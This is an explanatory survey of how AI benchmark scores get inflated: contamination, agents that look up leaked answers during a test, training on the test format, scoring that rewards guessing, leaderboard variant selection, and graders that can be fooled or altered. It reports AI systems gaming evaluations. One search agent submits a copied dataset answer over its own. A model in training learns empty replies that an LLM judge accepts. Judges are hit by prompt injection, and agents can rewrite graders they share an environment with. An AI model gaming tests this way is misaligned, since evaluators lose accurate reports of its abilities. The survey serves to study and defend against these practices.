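A developer can search its own training data for benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that overlapped in meaning. The check for meaning is needed because string matching misses paraphrased test items and can miss training sets derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. But the search covered only the questions, not reference answers or private scoring criteria, so it could miss a leak of hidden test rules like the one suspected in Kimi K3.1.

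Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, but they can search the web for test questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for 513 MMLU questions. It flagged a question if more than 30 per cent of its eight-word sequences turned up in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8 per cent met both conditions. Those answers could have been included in training data collected from the web, but the search can't show whether a particular model trained on them or remembers them. The paper also estimates that contamination adds about 5.4 points to scores in science and technology subjects. It calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring the effect on the models.

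Researchers can test for contamination without knowing what was in the training data by writing new questions. In the classic experiment, GSM1k (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time dropped very little. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

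*ConStat* (2024) refined the idea by classifying contamination according to how much the test must change before the extra points disappear. Rewording the questions removes the extra points from syntax-specific contamination, and replacing them with new questions of the same kind removes those from sample-specific contamination. Extra points from benchmark-specific contamination remain after both changes and disappear only on a different benchmark of the same skill. The method's estimates can be statistically weak. For one small Qwen model on GSM8K, *ConStat* estimated 6.4 points of benchmark-specific inflation, but the p-value was 17 per cent, which is too high to rule out chance.

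Newer experiments have found larger drops on coding tasks. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, slightly changes their requirements or starting code, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 per cent on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0. These drops are consistent with the models having memorised the original tasks, though the modified tasks may also be harder.

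### Answers looked up during the test

A model with web access can look up answers it hasn't memorised. As with Cybench's flags, it can search for the question, find a page that also gives the answer, and copy it. This doesn't help with unpublished questions.

Han and colleagues called this "search-time contamination" and measured it in three search agents from Perplexity, using the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). For about 3 per cent of the questions overall, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. In one logged case, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset, and submitted the one from the dataset.

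Questions with a published copy might be easier than others, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The rerun also showed that copies could help even when the first run showed no advantage. On GPQA, agents had done no better on questions where they found a copy than on the rest, but one of them, Sonar Deep Research, did worse on those questions once it could no longer reach the copies.

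A 15-point drop on 3 per cent of the questions lowers the total score by only about half a point. That matters mainly near the top of a ranking, where scores can be close. Han and colleagues mention two OpenAI models 2.2 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam. But they looked only for the benchmark's name in Hugging Face addresses, and answers also appear elsewhere. When they limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that newer pages, possibly including copies of the questions, had been helping.

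Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the content of the pages as well as their addresses. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three kinds of leak:

- the search results contain addresses that point to a benchmark or an exam site
- a page contains the question or its source, without the answer
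- a page contains both the question and the answer.

Only the last of these reliably helped. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95 per cent of those right. It got 84 per cent right on questions where it had only come across suspicious web addresses. If the two groups are equally difficult, finding answers raised its total score by about 2.5 percentage points. Web access as a whole raised the score by 15 points, from 72 to 87 per cent, so most of the benefit came from something other than finding the answers.

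Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4 per cent, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems too high. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8 per cent) and its score on those where no suspicious address came up (20.8 per cent), but the two sets may differ in difficulty. Their detector found leaked answers for only three of the questions. Even if the agent would have missed all three without help, the leaks would have added only about 2 points.

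A high rate of leaks can also have almost no effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without. Because it could answer nearly every question without searching, its score is a very poor measure of how well it does research.

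An evaluator who has the agent's logs can check them for copying. *Agent2World* (2025), which presents a system that writes simulated environments in code, searched everything its research agent had retrieved for any run of ten words or symbols that also appeared in the correct solution. On one benchmark, it found none in 18 cases. That rules out word-for-word copying, but the search would miss a solution with renamed variables. Wang and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge, which caught 83 per cent of the leaks that people had labelled on one benchmark, with no false alarms. Both methods need the logs, which are mostly unavailable for commercial systems.

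An agent may also recall a likely answer from training and use the web only to confirm it, which undermines a test of search skill even if no page lists the test questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Every agent scored below 2 per cent without web access, and with access they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of hard web searches. Some of that gap may come from harder questions, since *LiveBrowseComp* excludes widely reported events.

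### Training on the test task

The third route is to train on material that resembles the benchmark rather than on the test questions themselves. A developer who knows that a benchmark uses four-option questions can add thousands of other four-option questions to the training data. Developers can also do this less directly by filtering web text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a small program that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, so that the developer can keep only the top tenth of the text.

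Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that such preparation explains much of the apparent progress between older and newer models. They took 56 base models and compared those from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. Newer models often use more computing power, so they fitted the equation

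*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* the computing power used to train it, *c* the computing power at which models start to beat guessing, and *r* the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the accuracy advantage of newer models at equal computing power. *θ* was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra training before the test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

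Memorised test questions could also have given newer models an advantage, so a further experiment kept the questions and changed the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored without listing the options, by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Under this method, newer models led by about 1 point at most. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, the lead rose to 11 or 12 points. On MMLU, which usually lists the options, removing them cut the lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats. Newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

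The skill therefore carries over to any new question in the same format. To detect it, evaluators have to change the format as well as the questions.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think that nobody can effectively detect or forbid this kind of training. Their remedy is to do more of it, by giving all models the same task-specific training before they compare them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without the extra training, two benchmarks put an average pair of models in the same order about 76 per cent of the time. With it, they agreed about 88 per cent of the time. (In terms of Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76.)

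More agreement doesn't prove the new rankings are right, since benchmarks can agree because they share a bias. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a suitable training set, and Zhang and colleagues used only models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

The choice of training set can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses only one question with a known answer to teach the model the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and training rewards it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

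To check whether practising on the test questions itself inflated scores, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The scores were nearly the same. They then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter maths model and several versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions had reported scores 27 points higher on average, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared once every model had the same preparation. One exception, a version that had learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so equal preparation doesn't erase every difference between models.

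### Is it legitimate study?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task malpractice. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had done so had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The extra points are deserved only if people care about the benchmark's task itself. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, and few users need a model that picks letters from a list. The same goes for the medical exam, because patients don't come with a list of four diagnoses that includes the right one. On both tests, points from practice with the format are as undeserved as points from memorised answers, even though practising the format isn't cheating.

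GSM8K is a harder case because someone who works through 600,000 maths problems probably gets better at maths, which the benchmark is meant to measure, as well as learning the format. The disappearance of the 19-point gap shows that newer models had practised more, but that practice may still have taught them something useful. An evaluator could test this by giving the models multi-step arithmetic in a setting that looks nothing like a school problem, such as a set of invoices.

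The answer also depends on how the buyer plans to use the system. Wang and Heckel tested models on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which the model diagnoses a patient from the medical history, examination and test results. Base models did poorly before the preparation, but afterward they were about as accurate as human doctors. A hospital that intends to train the system on its own cases should look at the accuracy after preparation, while one that will use the system as delivered should look at the accuracy before it. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use.

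Even practice at an important task can do harm if it draws effort away from others. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, points out that benchmarks cover only some of the tasks that matter to society. A developer who knows which tasks are covered has a reason to concentrate on them, even if no test question leaks.

Suppose ten tasks matter equally to hospitals and the exam covers four. A developer that spreads its effort evenly might raise its system's score by 10 points on every task. If it puts all its effort into the four tested tasks, it might raise the score on each by 15 points, since further gains get harder. The exam score would then rise by 15 points, but the average over all ten tasks would rise by only 6. The 15-point gain reflects real skill, and new questions on the same four tasks would show it too. But a hospital that needs the other six tasks would be better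 off with the evenly trained system, even though it scores lower on the exam.

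## Scoring rules that reward the wrong thing when applied correctly

A grader can apply a scoring rule perfectly, to questions that no system has seen, and still give points for the wrong thing. Guessing is the simplest case. On the medical exam, a system that knows 60 of the 100 answers scores 60 if it leaves the rest blank and about 70 if it guesses. Only a different scoring rule would remove the extra ten points. New questions wouldn't, because the system can guess on those too. The doctor who re-reads the answers can't remove them either, because a lucky guess picks the same option as an informed answer.

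### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring rules that reward guessing help explain why language models still make up facts. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the system believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

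One review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where an AI judge marks responses on a ten-point scale, but the judge's instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four more well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, that give no credit for abstaining.

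OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If one point is deducted for each wrong answer, it scores 47 points lower, and both models score below a system that never answers.

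A later experiment shows that o4-mini, the older model, had been ahead because it guessed more often, rather than because it knew more. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran SimpleQA on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which got 16.0 and 20.6 per cent right. They then told both models to make their best guess whenever they were unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8 per cent right, against 20.2 for o4-mini.

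### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and a blank earns nothing. A system whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants systems to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold *t* therefore sets *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*, which gives

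*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The last column below applies this to a system that knows 60 answers on the medical exam and guesses blindly at the other 40.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Average score with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

A penalty of one third makes blind guessing pointless on average, but it doesn't discourage educated guesses. A candidate who can rule out two of the four options is right half the time and gains an average of a third of a point per question by answering. Under a penalty of 3, the same candidate should leave the question blank. An examiner can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving *t* points for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer.

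No threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, as some national exams do in their instructions, so that a system can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They also want the established benchmarks to adopt such penalties. They argue that a few extra tests for hallucination won't change much while all the others reward guessing.

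A test of a simple filter on four leading models showed the effect on developers. With the filter, the model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under plain accuracy, the filter lowered every model's score. Grok 4, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.36. With a stated penalty of 1, the filter raised all four scores, and Grok 4 went from 0.22 to 0.26.

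The filter's benefit depends more on the penalty than on announcing it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the filter helped even more, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. Announcing the penalty mainly raised the unfiltered model's score, from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues also report that the filter helps when the stated penalty is zero, but in that case they replaced the filter with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

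### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four unfiltered models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models responded even less to penalties. It told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets a tenth of the questions wrong loses an average of about nine points per question. The tests were GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA, and a slip in a calculation may be harder for a model to detect than a gap in its knowledge of the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

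More abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. When told to abstain if they were less than 75 per cent likely to be right, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Moon then added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The rate depended on the wording of the prompt and not on the threshold. Without the line, some models abstained on a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any reading of the rule.

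Training can teach a model to abstain when instructions don't. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles using reinforcement learning, with the penalty for wrong answers built into the reward. With no penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15 per cent wrong. Penalties between 1 and 5 cut wrong answers to below 2 per cent, and the model abstained mostly on the hard puzzles. At a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

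Each of those models had learned one fixed penalty. Earlier attempts to train a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states had failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in a popular training method. The method samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group is right and half is wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, but subtracting the average (−4) and dividing by the standard deviation (5) turns them into 1 and −1 again, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty.

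He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties. As they raised the stated confidence target from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model responds to the target, but its accuracy is still short of the 90 per cent that the strictest target requires.

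### Benchmarks that subtract points

Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, divides by the number of questions, and reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50 per cent confident. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that search a collection of documents before they answer, deducts 4 points for an error, which raises that threshold to 80 per cent.

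The tested products aren't told about that penalty. This makes the test realistic, because customers rarely state one either, and Kalai and colleagues concede that unstated rules have this advantage. But it also means a product tuned to answer at 50 per cent confidence can lose to one tuned for 80 per cent, even if it could answer just as many questions correctly.

A rule against wrong answers can also go too far in the other direction. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, uses a "non-hallucination rate":

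1 − wrong answers / (wrong answers + unanswered questions).

A system that refuses every question gets a perfect score of 1, so the score is useful only alongside one that counts correct answers. The Jais report gives both. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of facts, found that refusals can be common, with GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declining about half of its questions.

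### Proper scoring rules and the prize for first place

An examiner can also ask for a probability instead of a choice between answering and abstaining. A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a score of

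*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only (*q* − *p*)² depends on the report, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Proper rules are closely related to the penalties for wrong answers, since Moon notes that they are mixtures of threshold rules. The Brier score is an example. Suppose a system states a confidence of *q* in its answer, and the examiner then draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1. If *q* is above *t*, the system earns 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, which are the earlier rewards multiplied by 1 − *t*. If *q* is below *t*, it earns nothing. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one −*q*²/2. This is the Brier score multiplied by −1/2, plus half a point for a right answer. A system that can't know the threshold in advance does best by stating its true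 confidence.

A leaderboard can remove the incentive to forecast honestly if only first place matters. Suppose ten rivals each forecast 0.6 for an event whose true probability is 0.6, and the best score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. An eleventh entrant who also forecasts 0.6 wins 1 time in 11. If the entrant forecasts 1.0 instead, their Brier score is 0 when the event happens, against 0.16 for everyone else. The entrant then wins with probability 0.6, even though the exaggeration worsens their expected score from 0.24 to 0.40.

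The entrant doesn't need to exaggerate that much. A forecast of 0.61 also beats all ten rivals whenever the event happens, and it worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. But a rival with the same idea could forecast 0.62 and win, and 1.0 is the only forecast that no rival can exceed.

Adding more events doesn't solve the problem. Over 100 independent events of this kind, an entrant who always says 0.61 beats the ten honest rivals if at least 61 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 46 per cent. The organisers could restore the incentive to be honest by paying each forecaster according to their own score, but they can't control how much attention the public gives to first place.

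The same problem affects penalties for guessing. On the medical exam with a penalty of one third, guessing blindly at 40 questions leaves the expected score unchanged but gives the actual score a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so a developer who benefits only from first place has an incentive to have the system guess.

### Chatbot Arena: new questions, familiar voters

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, became the most closely watched ranking of AI models. A user types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also estimates strength in sports and online games. On the Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

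1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)),

where *s*_A and *s*_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe the Arena's prompts as dynamic and its scoring function as fixed and public. Users keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't memorise the questions, but voters' tastes change much more slowly. A voter who can't check an answer has to go by how it reads, and a developer can learn that voters like long, friendly and neatly formatted replies. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

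In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place in the Arena. The version that earned this rank was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released to the public. The Arena's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer, and they updated their policies. When they later tested the released version, it ranked around thirtieth. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, and the Arena had counted them correctly. That version would probably have scored high on new prompts too, because voters liked its answers.

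### The best of 27 entries

Meta had also tested many versions before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena votes and found that some companies could test several models anonymously and publish only the result they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the Arena.

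Even if all the entries are equally good, luck inflates the best score, as with the fifty guessers on the medical exam. Here the luck comes from the limited number of votes behind each score. If the random errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that none of the 27 scores exceeds the truth by more than *z* standard errors is Φ(*z*)^27, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single score does not. This equals one half at *z* = 1.95. On average, the highest score is 2.0 standard errors above the truth, which is the undeserved bonus a company can expect from publishing the best of 27 equally good entries.

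Singh and colleagues measured such errors by submitting the same model to the Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The published margins, roughly 20 points either way, imply a standard error of about 11 points. With errors of that size, the top score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high. A model with a 22-point lead over another wins only 53 per cent of votes between them, but 22 points can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

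Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the random error, the best score will be about 31 points above their average true strength. About half of that gap is luck, and half is a real advantage with voters.

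Their simulation of the same effect is less useful because the paper gives conflicting results. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points for twenty in another.

The Arena's organisers rejected much of the criticism. They replied that they publish scores only for models that companies release, and that a company isn't treated unfairly just because a competitor chose to run more tests. They also objected that the simulation treats the best variant's lead as luck, when some variants really are better than others.

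That last objection is valid but limited, and new votes can separate luck from a real advantage with voters. If the Arena discards the votes from private testing and scores the chosen variant only on votes cast afterwards, the lucky part of its lead disappears. This works like a fresh-item test, because the luck came from which users and prompts the variant happened to get. The advantage with voters remains. If it comes from better answers, the company deserves it, but if it comes from a chattier style, the company has selected for a weakness in the scoring, and more votes won't reveal that.

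Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The luckiest of three identical copies would gain about 9 points, compared with 22 for the luckiest of 27.

Private testing also gives companies more of the Arena's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with public weights shared less than a third. The researchers also trained versions of a model with different amounts of this data. Increasing its share of the training mix from zero to 70 per cent raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The data helped little on other tasks, so this is another case of training on the test task.

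### Correcting for length and style

The Arena's organisers have tried to remove the influence of style from the scores. Since 2024 they have offered a version of the ranking that adds the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model. The calculation estimates how much each feature sways voters and how strong each model is when those features are held equal. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

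Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but A's are usually twice as long and win 60 per cent of the votes for that reason alone. The ordinary calculation puts A about 70 points ahead. The corrected calculation compares votes where A's answer was much longer with votes where the lengths were similar. A has an advantage only when its answer is much longer, so the corrected calculation ranks the models as equal.

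This correction works only if the extra length adds nothing useful. An answer about a drug may be longer because it includes a warning that the other answer leaves out. If voters prefer it for that warning, the correction takes away points that the model deserves. The correction also covers only features that someone has thought to count, such as length or the number of headings, so a developer can still gain votes by training a model to flatter its users.

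Contest organisers had to fix their scoring rules well before the Arena existed. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) describes a challenge he helped run around 2019, in which AI systems marked brain tumours on scans and showed where they were unsure. To reward safety, the organisers first considered penalising systems for marking healthy tissue as a tumour, but a system could avoid every penalty by always reporting "no tumour". If they also required systems to find the tumours, a system might lose points for a single misplaced spot on the far side of the brain, which would make no difference to the surgeon.

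The organisers launched the challenge after many rounds of changes, but contestants still found ways to raise the safety score without building safer tools. Gal mentions some who exploited "a sort of denominator underflow", where a number the formula divided by became too small for the computer to handle properly. The organisers revised the metric for the following year. Keeping the scans secret would have done little to prevent this trick, because the weakness was in the formula they applied to every patient.

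## Graders that can be fooled or altered

A scoring rule can be sound even when the grader that applies it is faulty. The program that gives full marks for listing all four letters misapplies the medical exam's rule, so the examiners can keep the rule and replace the program.

### Checks that are too weak

Many graders check for something that usually accompanies a correct answer but can also occur without one. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the repaired code passes a set of unit tests, which can miss important cases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of the tasks without a correct fix. These errors put 24 per cent of the top 50 places in the ranking in the wrong order.

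The effect was larger on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. Its grader runs each program on random inputs and compares the results with correct ones. The inputs weren't varied enough, and Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark overstated agents' ability to write correct programs by 31 percentage points. For example, a function called ReLU returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

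An agent that hands in incomplete work can benefit from a weak check even if it isn't trying to cheat. Flawed checks can also reject good work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of the problems it examined. That figure alone is not enough to determine whether the flaws raised or lowered scores.

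### AI judges and answers without content

No simple program can grade an essay or an open-ended reply, so many benchmarks use another language model as the judge. The judge may score answers on features unrelated to quality, or follow text in an answer as if it were part of its own instructions.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the question was. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, the judge preferred this text to a real model's answers 86.5 per cent of the time after an adjustment for length, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified model at the time. The constant text also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the best verified model's 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified score was 8.96.

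Constant answers that merely tried to persuade the judge, such as by praising themselves, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. The successful text imitated the format of the judge's input, which caused the judge to misidentify the answers it was comparing. Zheng and colleagues refined this text on a separate public collection of questions, without using the benchmarks' own. The points therefore came entirely from exploiting the scoring, and new questions would not have removed them.

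The judge in those experiments was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer judges had a simpler weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that receive a question, the correct answer and a response, and decide whether the response matches the correct answer. The researchers discovered the weakness while using such a judge to grade a model during training. The model's answers shrank to stock openings such as "Solution", with nothing after them, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested ten such empty responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions.

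| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

(Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

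Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4o did but accepted more than four times as many empty responses, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably predict how it handles strange ones. Larger judges weren't always harder to fool either, since the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion.

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own judge, a small model they trained on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 responses that consisted only of an opening sentence and were marked wrong. For some tasks, hiding the question from the judge is an even easier remedy. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, its acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 88 per cent to zero.

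LLM judges from 2026 are very accurate on ordinary answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested several on about 250 answers. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 96.8 per cent of the time. But the wording of the prompt mattered. With a longer prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 99.6 to 82.3 per cent, mostly because it became too strict. Gemini 3.7 Flash made few mistakes with any prompt, and every mistake came from being too lenient.

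Reliability also varies with the subject. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found judges steady on two sets of safety tests but less steady when marking essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most erratic judge on the essays and the steadiest on one of the safety sets, while the reverse was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are encouraging for everyday use, but they don't establish that current judges would resist text written to deceive them. GPT-4o also agreed well with people, but it still accepted one in seven empty responses.

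### Grading in a place the agent can reach

After an agent writes code or runs commands, many benchmarks run the grader in the same computer environment where the agent worked, or read the results from a file there. An agent that can change the grading program or that file can set its own score.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool called BenchJack to look for such faults. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark grades, search the code for known types of flaw, and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving anything. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way, leave it unmodified until the run starts, and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

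The search uses eight classes of flaw drawn from earlier incidents. The last column of the table sorts them into item gaming and scoring gaming, a distinction that is not in the original scheme.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | Both |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | Item |
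| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as program code | Scoring |
| Judge prompt injection | An AI judge reads the answer as instructions | Scoring |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for words or numbers that a bad answer can also contain | Scoring |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader skips a check or treats an error as a pass | Scoring |
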